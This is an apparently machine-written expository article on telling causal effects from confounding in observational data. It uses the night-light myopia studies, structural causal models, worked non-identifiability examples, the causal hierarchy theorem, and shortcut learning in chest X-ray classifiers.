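# Separating causal influence from confounding in observational data

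## Three causal graphs behind one correlation

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies how changing one quantity affects another. Much of the data it uses is observational, such as hospital files, surveys and sales logs, which people record without setting the value of the input they care about. In such data, an input X and an output Y may be correlated because X influences Y, because a common cause Z influences both, or for both reasons. If the common cause is the only reason, changing X does nothing to Y. Statisticians call dependence that comes from a common cause confounding, and the difficulty is to tell how much of a correlation comes from confounding and how much from the effect of X on Y. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, name three main frameworks for formalising such questions: potential outcomes, structural equation models and directed acyclic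 graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.

In May 1999 *Nature* published a correlation of this kind. Graham Quinn, Richard Stone and colleagues had asked the parents of 479 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia how they had lit the child's room at night before the child turned two. Of the 172 children who slept in the dark, 10% became nearsighted (myopic), the Los Angeles Times reported in *Night Lights Linked to Babies’ Nearsightedness*. The figure was 34% for the 232 who had a night light and 55% for the 75 who slept with a lamp or overhead light on.

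Let X be the lighting and Y the later myopia. Light may cause myopia, since myopia commonly comes from excessive growth of the eyeball after birth, and studies in birds and monkeys had suggested that light during sleep can stimulate that growth. But myopia also runs in families, and parents who see poorly have a reason to leave a light on. Parental myopia could then be a common cause Z of both X and Y, with the lighting having no effect on the eye. Or the lighting and the parents' genes could both contribute to the child's myopia.

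```
purely causal graph:       X → Y
purely confounded graph:   X ← Z → Y
mixed graph:               X ← Z → Y   together with   X → Y
```

In March 2000 two other groups published replies in the same journal. Zadnik, Jones, Irvin and colleagues studied 1,220 children in *Myopia and ambient night-time lighting* (2000). They found myopia in 84 of the 417 who had slept in darkness (20%), 128 of the 758 with a night light (17%) and 10 of the 45 with full room light (22%). Lighting was also associated with the number of myopic parents. In a smaller sample of 213, Gwiazda, Ong, Held and colleagues found myopia in 20% of children with night lights and 20% of those without. Families with two myopic parents used more lighting, and their children were more often myopic.

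The purely confounded graph needs these two links, from Z to X and from Z to Y. It does not fit the data perfectly, though, because a common cause strong enough to raise myopia from 10% to 55% should have left some trace in the newer samples, where the proportions are flat. The Philadelphia group replied that their patients were younger and far more often myopic, so light might still matter for children predisposed to a severe form. The National Eye Institute, in *Myopia Development and Nighttime Light Exposure in Infancy* (2000), held that the hypothesis needed more supporting data before it could be accepted.

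### Seeing X and setting X

To state exactly where the three graphs differ, one needs a structural causal model. In the version that Pearl (2009) sets out in *Causal inference in statistics*, each variable gets a function, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. The noise terms are independent of one another. For the mixed graph:

```
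Z = f_Z(U_Z)
X = f_X(Z, U_X)
Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)
```

Removing X from f_Y makes the graph purely confounded, and removing Z from either f_X or f_Y makes it purely causal. The equals sign in these equations means "takes its value from", a direction that ordinary algebra does not preserve. If X is a disease and Y a symptom, one can solve y = βx + u for x, and the symptom then appears to cause the disease, whereas the arrows in the graph keep the direction. Pearl also points out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow assumes that the influence is zero, while including one only allows for an influence whose strength must be determined from data. The mixed graph is therefore the cautious default, and anyone who prefers one of the pure graphs has to justify the missing arrow.

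Each function stays the same when another one changes, so we can define an intervention. Setting X to x from outside, written do(x), means replacing f_X with X = x and leaving the other functions alone. Z affected X only through f_X, so the replacement removes the arrow Z → X, as it would any other arrow into X. The arrows out of X stay.

P(y|x) is the probability of y among cases where X happened to equal x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody set X to x for everyone. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Causal Inference* illustrate the difference with a mother who notices that tall children read better than short ones. She stretches her small child on a device, but his reading does not change. Height predicts reading, presumably because age affects both.

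In the mixed graph the two quantities are sums over the same terms with different weights:

```
P(y|x)     = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x)
P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)
```

Among children who slept with the lamp on, myopic parents are over-represented, and P(z|x) carries that imbalance into the first sum. If someone installs lamps in every nursery, the lamp is no longer evidence about the parents, and each kind of parent counts with its share of the population. (An analyst who has a record of Z can compute the second sum from observational data, a method known as adjustment.)

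In the purely causal graph the two sums agree, because either Z does not influence X, so the weights are equal, or Z influences Y only through X, so the weights make no difference. In the purely confounded graph P(y|x,z) does not depend on x, so the second sum reduces to P(y). For example, if X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 in 80% of cases with X = 1 and 20% of cases with X = 0, then setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 0.8 under the purely causal graph and 0.5 under the purely confounded one.

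Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, define confounding bias between X and Y as a difference between P(y|do(x)) and P(y|x), provided Y does not influence X. They call Z a common cause of X and Y if setting Z changes X while Y stays fixed, and changes Y while X stays fixed. A price cut on lamps would fail this test because it could affect the children's eyes only through the lamps.

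### Where else dependence comes from

The idea that a correlation needs a causal explanation goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956. His common cause principle, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), is that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or a third, earlier event causes both. The common cause also "screens off" the two events from each other, meaning that they are independent given whether it occurred.

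Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading lady and leading man tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat together. Suppose the food is tainted (Z) on 10% of nights, and that each actor independently falls ill with probability 0.8 when the food is tainted and 0.1 when it is not. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. On nights when she is ill (X = 1), he is ill (Y = 1) with probability 0.073/0.17, or about 0.43. If she were made ill by some other means, written do(X = 1), his probability of illness would stay at 0.17.

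Philosophers have disputed the common cause principle. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process produces a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. The process causes both, yet they remain correlated even when we consider only the times it runs. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Entangled particles are harder to dismiss as a counterexample, but they matter little for hospital or sales records.

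Reichenbach's list also includes a case that the three graphs leave out, in which Y causes X. Time order often rules it out. Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, give the example of a patient's health and earlier treatments. Lighting before the age of two likewise comes before myopia at school age, but the record of the lighting does not, because parents supplied it years later. The Philadelphia group argued against their critics that, after the publicity of 1999, parents of myopic children might under-report a habit they feared had done harm. Such under-reporting would add an arrow from Y to the recorded X.

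The other source is selection, the way cases get into the data, which works through a different arrangement of arrows. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The mixed graph has two paths from X to Y, the arrow X → Y and the path X ← Z → Y, which is called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into X. A variable with two arrows leading out of it, like Z, is a fork. A fork creates dependence between X and Y because X is evidence about Z, and Z affects Y. The leading lady's illness is evidence of bad food, and bad food makes the leading man's illness more likely. Looking only at nights with tainted food blocks the path, because her illness then adds no information about the food.

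A collider, X → W ← Y, behaves in the opposite way. W is a common effect of X and Y. If X and Y arise independently, they stay independent no matter how many effects they share, but they become dependent once one conditions on W. In Pearl's example, someone tosses two coins and says that at least one came up tails. The second coin must then be tails if the first is heads, but it is tails only half the time if the first is tails. This is Berkson's paradox, and conditioning on a descendant of W can produce it too. Pearl's general rule, d-separation, covers longer paths. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in the set. When the set blocks every path between X and Y, they are independent given the set.

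Chen and colleagues illustrate selection with the example of a car mechanic. A car starts if its battery has charge and its starter works, and across all cars, flat batteries and broken starters are independent. The mechanic, however, sees only cars that failed to start. Among those, a charged battery means that the starter must be broken, while a flat battery leaves the starter's fault rate at its ordinary level. The two faults are therefore dependent in the mechanic's data, although they have no common cause and neither influences the other. Chen and colleagues extend Reichenbach's principle to cover such hidden selection. They also note that an analyst can often be sure that some non-causal dependence exists without knowing whether a common cause or selection produced it. Researchers have to exclude selection through study design, by controlling who enters the data and why.

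Zadnik and colleagues objected that the Philadelphia children, who came from an eye clinic that took referrals, do not represent myopic children in general. Myopia brings children to an eye clinic, and if parents who use night lights are also quicker to ask for a referral, then attendance is a collider. But when either cause is enough to get a case into the data, as in the garage example, selection adds *negative* dependence, which is the wrong sign to explain the rise in myopia from 10% to 55%. The clinic is a good reason to doubt that those percentages hold for children in general, but a weaker explanation of why they rise with the light.

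### The linear model

With straight-line relations the three graphs become three settings of the same pair of equations. Janzing and Schölkopf write them for many inputs at once; for a single X they are

```
X = bZ + E
Y = aX + cZ + F
```

Here Z, E and F are independent with mean zero, and Z has variance 1. The coefficient a is the causal effect of X on Y, so raising X by one unit from outside changes the mean of Y by a. If b = 0, Z does not affect X, and cZ adds noise to Y, as F does. If c = 0, Z affects Y only through X and is another source of variation in X. In either case, the graph is purely causal. If only a = 0, the graph is purely confounded, and if all three coefficients are nonzero, it is mixed.

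The covariance of X and Y works out to a·Var(X) + bc, so the slope of the ordinary regression line of Y on X is

```
slope = a + bc / Var(X),   where Var(X) = b² + Var(E)
```

The first term is the effect of X on Y, and the second is confounding. If b = c = 1 and Var(E) = 1, the confounding term is 0.5. With a = 0, the line then has slope 0.5 although X has no effect on Y. With a = 0.5, the slope is 1, twice the true effect. With a = −0.5, the slope is zero, so X is uncorrelated with Y even though it lowers Y.

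The product bc also helps explain the flat proportions in the myopia letters. If a = 0, and X and Y are scaled to variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is bc, the correlation of Z with X times the correlation of Z with Y. As a rough example, if parental myopia had a correlation of 0.3 with both night lighting and the child's myopia, lighting and the child's myopia would correlate at only 0.09, which is easy to miss among 213 children. The purely confounded graph is therefore consistent with the weak or absent link found in 2000. It fits the steep gradient found in 1999 less easily, because parental myopia would have to be much more strongly correlated with both lighting and the child's myopia.

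Fitting a model to observational data gives an estimate of P(y|x), which is enough for forecasting as long as X keeps arising the way it did when the data were collected. But a parent who switches off the lamp sets X directly, as does a firm that places an ad or recommends a product (the cases in the Carnegie Mellon University notes). Y then changes only by the causal effect of X, however strong the correlation was.

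## Why the observed dependence cannot decide between the graphs

Take again the example in which X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 in 80% of cases with X = 1 and 20% of cases with X = 0. Once an analyst has so many cases that sampling error no longer matters, four proportions hold everything the data contain:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two groups differ by 0.6. The four models below all generate exactly this table, but the effect of X on Y is 0.6 in one of them and 0, 0.2 and −0.12 in the others.

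In the purely causal model, X is a fair coin toss, and Y takes the value of X with probability 0.8 and the opposite value otherwise. This model produces the table. Because X and Y have no common cause, setting X gives the same probabilities for Y, 0.8 and 0.2, as observing X, so the effect of X on Y is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In the purely confounded model, Z is the fair coin. X and Y each copy Z, independently of one another, except that each flips to the opposite value with probability q. They agree when neither flips or both do, so q has to satisfy

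```
(1 − q)² + q² = 0.8,   so   q(1 − q) = 0.1   and   q = (1 − √0.6)/2 ≈ 0.1127
check: 0.8873² + 0.1127² = 0.7873 + 0.0127 = 0.8000
```

X and Y are equal with probability 0.8. By symmetry, both are 1 with probability 0.4 and both are 0 with probability 0.4, and each of the two cases where they differ has probability 0.1. Setting X changes neither Z nor Y, so Y is 1 half the time whatever value X is set to, and the effect of X on Y is 0.

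For a mixed model, let X copy Z with flip probability 0.1, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.15 + 0.2x + 0.5z. Z is 1 in 90% of the cases with X = 1 and in 10% of the cases with X = 0, but in 50% of all cases, which is the share that counts when someone sets X:

```
P(Y=1|X=1)     = 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80
P(Y=1|X=0)     = 0.15 + 0   + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20
P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60
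P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.15 + 0   + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40
```

The effect is 0.2. It can also have the opposite sign from the correlation. Let the flip probability be 0.05, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.16 − 0.12x + 0.8z:

```
P(Y=1|X=1)     = 0.16 − 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.80
P(Y=1|X=0)     = 0.16 + 0    + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20
P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.16 − 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.5  = 0.44
P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.16 + 0    + 0.8 × 0.5  = 0.56
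```

Here the effect is −0.12. If X is a drug and Y is recovery, the drug does harm. The people who take it still recover four times as often as those who don't, because nearly everyone who takes it was likely to recover anyway.

Such a reversal can come from sensible decisions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which physicians usually prescribe a drug to patients with hypertension. In this example, only patients with a natural resistance to the disease being treated develop hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Survival is 74% among those who took the drug and 32% among those who did not, but 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% would survive if nobody did.

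The confounded and mixed models obey one equation:

```
0.6 = (effect of X) + (effect of Z on Y) × (difference in P(Z=1) between the X groups)

purely confounded:    0    + 0.7746 × 0.7746
mixed:                0.2  + 0.5    × 0.8
mixed, sign reversed: −0.12 + 0.8   × 0.9
```

The data supply the 0.6 on the left and nothing on the right, so one equation has three unknowns. The effect is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the observed distribution and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely. (In the terminology of *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), the effects that remain possible make up the identified set.)

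### Why a hidden Z cannot be tested for

The analyst could tell these models apart by testing whether X and Y are independent given Z, but only with data on Z. Among cases with Z = 1, the purely confounded model has Y = 1 in 88.7% of cases whether X is 0 or 1. The mixed model with effect 0.2 has Y = 1 in 85% of those with X = 1 and 65% of those with X = 0.

Reconstructing the values of the unobserved common cause Z from X and Y does not help, as Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2019) explain in *We Are Not Your Real Parents*. The analyst has to choose a value of Z for every case, and some set of choices always makes X and Y independent given Z, even if no common cause ever existed. The simplest choice is Z = X, which makes X constant within each value of Z and therefore independent of Y. Comparing likelihoods (the probability each model gives to the data) doesn't help either, because the confounded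 graph with Z = X already fits as well as the causal one, and searching for a better Z can only raise its likelihood.

For the running table, this choice produces a fifth model, in which a coin Z fixes X exactly and Y copies Z, not X, with probability 0.8. The same move works in general. Take any model with an arrow X → Y and write the equation for X out inside the equation for Y:

```
Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)   becomes   Y = f_Y(f_X(Z, U_X), Z, U_Y)
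```

Each case keeps its X and Y, so every dataset stays the same. But Y now depends on the causes of X instead of X itself, which makes the noise term U_X a second common cause of X and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues make this change to their hospital example, and in the rewritten model the drug has no influence on survival. The rewritten model may well be far-fetched, since whatever led to the prescription would have to affect the patient by some route other than the pill. That is a good reason to reject it, but it comes from medical knowledge rather than from the table.

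### Normal distributions

Continuous measurements are no more help than four proportions in deciding between the graphs if the variables are jointly normal (Gaussian). If every variable in the linear model with coefficients a, b and c is normal with mean zero, the joint distribution of X and Y depends on only three numbers, Var(X), Var(Y) and Cov(X,Y), but the model has five free parameters: a, b, c, Var(E) and Var(F).

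Janzing and Schölkopf show that any such distribution can pass for a purely causal one. Set

```
â  = Cov(X,Y) / Var(X)
F' = Y − âX
so that   Cov(F',X) = Cov(X,Y) − â·Var(X) = 0
```

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so F' qualifies as a noise term, and Y = âX + F' is a purely causal model. In the purely confounded case with a = 0, b = c = 1 and both noise variances equal to 1, Var(X) = Var(Y) = 2 and Cov(X,Y) = 1. The model Y = 0.5X + F', with Var(F') = 1.5, gives the same values, since 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. No sample of X and Y can therefore distinguish the two models, yet raising X by one unit raises the mean of Y by 0.5 in the rewritten model and has no effect on Y in the original.

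The construction also works for a vector of inputs, with â as the ordinary regression coefficients. It fails if the variables are not normal, because F' is then uncorrelated with X but in general not independent of it.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the running table is not a special case. They sort questions into three layers, which they name after Pearl. Layer 1 is about seeing, as in P(y|x), layer 2 is about doing, as in P(y|do(x)), and layer 3 is about counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. A structural causal model determines the answers to all three kinds of question. Layer 2 *collapses* to layer 1 for a given model if every other model of the same variables that gives the same layer 1 answers also gives the same layer 2 answers. Layer 3 can collapse to layer 2 in the same sense. If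 layer 2 collapsed to layer 1 for the true model, an analyst could compute the effects of interventions from any model that fits the observational data.

By the causal hierarchy theorem, the layers almost never collapse. Bareinboim and colleagues represent each model by its answers at layer 3, which makes it a point in a finite-dimensional space, and show that the points where any collapse occurs have total volume (Lebesgue measure) zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over that space therefore has probability zero of showing a collapse, just as a dart thrown at a square has probability zero of landing exactly on a given line.

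The result is even stronger for the step from seeing to doing, where layer 2 *never* collapses to layer 1. If some variable in the true model depends on another, a second model can produce the same data with all the variables depending only on a single hidden cause. If no variable depends on another, we can add a dependence that does not show in the data. Suppose that half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are independent. The treatment may do nothing, or a quarter of patients may recover only with the treatment but never take it, while the treatment has no effect on anyone else. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recovery from one half to three quarters, although treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the data.

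The theorem shows that observational data leave some question about interventions unanswered for every model, as long as the analyst allows every model of the same variables. It does not rule out answering such questions once the analyst excludes some models. For instance, if X comes before Y in time, we know without further data that setting Y cannot change X.

The theorem also applies to more flexible learners. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that for almost any true model, some structural causal model whose functions are neural networks reproduces the observational distribution perfectly but behaves differently under intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a similar example for decision processes, in which an agent's actions change the state of its surroundings. Its two environments produce the same recorded behaviour but respond differently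 when someone intervenes to set the actions.

### What faithfulness adds

Many methods for learning graphs from data assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph by d-separation. This assumption rules out coincidences, such as the linear model with a = −0.5, where confounding exactly cancels the effect of X, or the treatment that would help only the patients who never take it.

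The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation needs finely tuned numbers. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites the known result that, for a fixed graph, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero. The underlying reason, according to Janzing and Schölkopf, is that mechanisms that arise independently of each other are unlikely to satisfy an exact equation between their parameters. The defence is weaker for systems built to cancel a disturbance, such as thermostats, and in small samples, where a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one.

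Faithfulness lets an analyst infer a missing arrow from an independence. X and Y are dependent in the running table, so there is no independence an analyst can use, and the purely causal, purely confounded and mixed graphs are all faithful to the table.

Recording a third variable does not always determine the graph. Let M be a fair coin that X and Y each copy with flip probability 0.1127, which is the purely confounded model with the common cause recorded. Now let X be the coin, let M copy X, and let Y copy M, with the same flip probability. The three-way table of X, M and Y is identical. In both models X and Y are independent given M, and no other independence holds, but the effect of X on Y is 0 in the fork X ← M → Y and 0.6 in the chain X → M → Y. Choosing between them requires knowing whether M comes before or after X. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a similar pair, a chain and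 its reversal. Other patterns are more informative. For example, if X and Y are independent but become dependent given M, then M is a collider or a descendant of one.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much ambiguity remains under faithfulness. The analysis assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that every combination of values occurs. For a typical distribution with no independences, each of the n! orderings of n variables gives a faithful model that fits the same observational data but predicts different results for interventions. Ten variables have 3,628,800 orderings. If the analyst also knows the graph, the observational data determine the result of every intervention.

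### More data

A larger sample reduces the error in estimating P(y|x), but under confounding this is the wrong quantity for measuring causal influence. Ramos (2026) formalizes this as a limit theorem in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*. A hidden Z causes both Y and a series of measurable variables X₁, X₂, and so on, none of which affects Y. Each of these variables is a proxy for Z, a measured variable that carries partial information about a hidden cause. Researchers record more and more variables, test each for an association with Y, and interpret a significant result as "X causes Y", assuming that nothing unmeasured confounds the two.

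A rich enough dataset includes at least one proxy whose covariance with Y is not zero, so a standard test rejects "no association" with a probability that tends to one as the sample grows. The researchers read each rejection as causation, so the probability that they accept the false claim also tends to one.

In the purely confounded model of the running table, the difference between the groups is about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.08 for 100 cases and 0.008 for 10,000, even though the causal effect is 0. An association from weak confounding takes more cases to detect. For example, parental myopia might induce a correlation of roughly 0.09 between night lighting and a child's myopia, which is about 1.3 standard errors from zero among 213 children and 9 among 10,000.

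Ramos points out that replication does not catch the mistake, because the association is real and a second study at least as large will probably find it again. The mistake also does not come from searching the data for chance associations. The theorem adds little mathematically to the definition of a consistent test, and it depends on researchers testing one variable at a time and never doubting the no-confounding assumption. Researchers who use several proxies together may learn enough about Z to correct the error. Ramos concludes that an observational study measures how large the effect would be if X caused Y, but does not test whether X causes Y.

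### How far the models can disagree

If two models fit the data equally well, an analyst who sees only the data has to give the same answer whichever is true. In the running table, the effect is 0.6 under the purely causal model and −0.12 under the sign-reversed one. These are 0.72 apart, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.36 under one of the models. More generally, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that any learning method's worst-case rate of wrong answers about interventions is at least half the largest rate at which two models that fit the data disagree. This bound does not shrink to zero with sample size if an allowed intervention would produce combinations of values that never occur in the data.

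In an experiment with images of three handwritten digits, the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Convolutional networks (a standard design for images) trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images of the same sort. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as the hue-based labels did. Accuracy on held-out images could not have revealed this, because those images had the same link between hue and digit.

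Emadi measures the disagreement in bits, as the extra information needed to specify the results of interventions once the observational distribution is known. In one construction, each of m first-layer variables copies a coin flip, and each of m second-layer variables is 1 exactly when the coin and all the first-layer variables with arrows into it are 1. In the observational data, all the variables are always equal, whichever arrows exist. But setting a first-layer variable to 0 forces the second-layer variables it points to to be 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Specifying which of the m² possible arrows exist takes m² bits. If m = 10 and the arrows are chosen at random, a learner has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting every intervention right, however many observational records it sees.

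This case is extreme because the variables never differ from one another in the data. Another of Emadi's constructions has no such gaps, and the analyst even knows that the graph is mixed. X and Y are binary, and all four combinations are equally common. In one version, half of the cases with X = 0 have Y fixed at 0 regardless of X, and the other half have Y fixed at 1. Among the cases with X = 1, Y copies X in half and does the opposite in the other half. The average effect is 0. In the other version, Y is fixed at 1 in half of the cases with X = 0 and fixed at 0 in half of the cases with X = 1, and it copies X in all the rest. Setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 three quarters of the time and setting it to 0 gives Y = 1 one quarter of the time, so the average effect is 0.5. Knowing the right graph is therefore not enough to determine the effect when the common cause is hidden.

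### Can assumptions about mechanisms break the tie?

Few analysts consider every conceivable model plausible, and restricting the class of models can make the effect identifiable. Emadi notes that in linear models without hidden common causes, the causal structure is identifiable if the noise terms are not normal, or if they are normal with equal variances. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken penalize the hidden cause for its complexity, so an invented Z no longer has an unfair advantage.

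These assumptions help, but they add information that the data lack. Ibeling and Icard prove a topological version of the hierarchy theorem, in which hypotheses that data can verify correspond to open sets of models. The models for which experiments would settle all counterfactual questions form a set that contains no nonempty open set, so no amount of data could confirm that the true model is one of them. They conclude more generally that assumptions strong enough to justify causal inference cannot be verified statistically. Data can still refute some of these assumptions, as when a noise term assumed to be independent of X turns out to depend on it.

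Even a strong preference for simplicity does not determine the effect in the running table. It would eliminate the two mixed models, which each need four numbers besides the fair coin, but it would keep both the purely causal and the purely confounded model, which need one each. The effect is 0.6 in the causal model and 0 in the confounded model.

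## What a predictive model learns from a confounded input

The effect of X on Y differs across the four models behind the running table, but training on data from any of them produces the same predictor. Training searches for the function with the smallest average error on the recorded cases, and that average depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, which the four models share.

Suppose a predictor gives f(x) as the probability that Y = 1, and training minimises squared error. If p is the share with Y = 1 among cases with X = x, the average error on those cases is

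```
p(1 − p) + (p − f(x))²
```

The first term is noise that no function of X can remove. The second is zero when f(x) = p, so the best predictor is P(Y=1|x). Most classifiers instead minimise log loss, −p log f(x) − (1 − p) log(1 − f(x)), whose derivative is also zero at f(x) = p. A flexible enough model with enough data therefore learns P(y|x) under all three graphs, and a less flexible one, such as a straight line, gets as close to it as its form allows.

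For the running table, the trained predictor gives 0.8 for X = 1 and 0.2 for X = 0, and its squared error is 0.16. In the mixed model with effect 0.2, the probabilities under intervention are 0.6 and 0.4. A predictor that gave these probabilities would have an error of 0.16 + 0.2² = 0.20 on the recorded data. Training would therefore move a model away from the correct probabilities under intervention even if it started with them. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) warn medical researchers in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* that models built for prediction may use spurious associations even when a causal relationship exists.

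### Regression with many inputs

In linear regression, the single-input slope a + bc/Var(X) is a special case of an exact formula that Janzing and Schölkopf derive for the fitted coefficients of a vector of inputs X = (X₁, …, X_d). The vector a holds the effect of each input on Y, the vector b holds the effect of Z on each input, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with Σᵢⱼ = Cov(X_i, X_j). As before, Z has variance 1, all means are zero, and Z, E and F are independent.

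```
X = bZ + E
Y = a·X + cZ + F

average squared error of w·X:  Var(Y) − 2 w·Cov(X,Y) + w·Σw
smallest where Σw = Cov(X,Y),  so  â = Σ⁻¹ Cov(X,Y)

Cov(X,Y) = Cov(X, a·X) + c Cov(X,Z) + Cov(X,F)
         = Σa + cb + 0

â = a + cΣ⁻¹b
```

As with a single input, the first term is the effect and the second is confounding. Since Cov(X,Z) = b, the vector Σ⁻¹b holds the coefficients from regressing Z on the inputs. The fitted model's prediction therefore includes c times the best linear estimate of the hidden Z from the inputs.

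An example with two inputs shows which coefficients the confounding changes. X₁ raises Y by 1 per unit and has no connection to Z, while X₂ responds to Z but has no effect on Y. This gives a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and we set c = 1. The noise terms of the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5.

```
Σ = | 1    0.5 |      Σ⁻¹b = (−0.286, 0.571)
    | 0.5  2   |      â    = ( 0.714, 0.571)
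```

The regression gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.571, although changing X₂ has no effect on Y. It also gives X₁ a coefficient of 0.714 instead of 1, because X₁ shares noise with X₂ and the regression uses X₁ to improve its estimate of Z. An analyst who suspects that X₂ is a proxy for another variable therefore can't just ignore its coefficient and trust the coefficient of X₁.

Confounding can also be spread across many inputs, so that no single coefficient reveals it. Suppose d inputs each equal Z plus independent noise of variance 1, none affects Y, and c = 1. Each input then gets the coefficient 1/(d + 1). With 1,000 inputs, each coefficient is about 0.001, which looks negligible, but together the inputs recover 99.9% of the variance of Z. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so a model can identify almost perfectly where a picture was taken even if no single pixel stands out.

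The formula for â does not include the number of cases, so a larger sample only concentrates the fitted coefficients more tightly around â, not a. In the single-input example, where X has no effect and the slope is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.087 with 100 cases and 0.0009 with a million. An analyst with a million cases would report a slope between 0.498 and 0.502, even though X has no effect.

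### When the link between X and Z changes

The damage appears when the predictor meets data in which X arises differently. Take the mixed model in which X copies Z with flip probability 0.1 and Y is 1 with probability 0.15 + 0.2x + 0.5z. The trained predictor gives 0.8 and 0.2, so as a yes-or-no guess it says Y = 1 when X = 1 and Y = 0 when X = 0. That guess is right in 85% of the cases where X and Z agree (both 1 or both 0) and in 35% of the cases where they differ. If m is the share of cases in which they agree,

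```
accuracy = 0.85 m + 0.35 (1 − m)

training data, m = 0.9:        0.765 + 0.035 = 0.80
X independent of Z, m = 0.5:   0.425 + 0.175 = 0.60
agreement reversed, m = 0.1:   0.085 + 0.315 = 0.40
```

Nothing about how Y responds to X and Z has changed between these lines. Only the arrow from Z to X has. The same sum for the other models gives quite different falls from the same starting point:

| Model | Effect of X on Y | Accuracy in training data | X independent of Z | X agrees with Z in 10% of cases |
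|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely causal | 0.6 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed | 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Purely confounded | 0 | 80% | 50% | 19% |
| Mixed, sign reversed | −0.12 | 80% | 44% | 12% |

In the purely causal model, Y depends only on X, so it doesn't matter how X got its value. In the others, the predictor keeps giving probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 even when its accuracy changes, so users can't detect the change from the scores. At 40% accuracy, they would do better to reverse its predictions.

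Intervening on X breaks its link with Z in the same way, so setting X = 1 in the mixed model gives Y = 1 in 60% of cases, not the predicted 80%. Moving everyone from X = 0 to X = 1 raises the share with Y = 1 by 20 percentage points, whereas the two predictions differ by 60. A firm that needs a gain of at least 30 points to recover its costs would rely on the predictor, make the change and lose money, even though the predictor's forecasts had been accurate on every test.

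A confounded input is harmless, though, and often valuable, for forecasting when conditions stay the same. If Reichenbach's leading lady calls in sick, the manager is right to warn the leading man's understudy, even though her illness has no effect on his. In the purely confounded model, dropping X because it is not a cause would cut accuracy from 80% to 50%. The manager's forecast works until the actors stop eating together, which removes the shared cause of their illnesses.

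### Chest X-rays and the hospital

When a model relies on such an association and loses accuracy where the association no longer holds, researchers call this shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as the use of spurious correlations or confounding factors that predict the label in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. Robert Geirhos and colleagues formalised the idea in 2020, but the best-known medical case is older.

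Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They reserved 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's patient network for outside testing. They mainly measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

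A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. The combined AUC was higher than either hospital's because their pneumonia rates were so different. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as pneumonia and 1.2% of those from NIH, so more than nine in ten positive cases came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten negative ones from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

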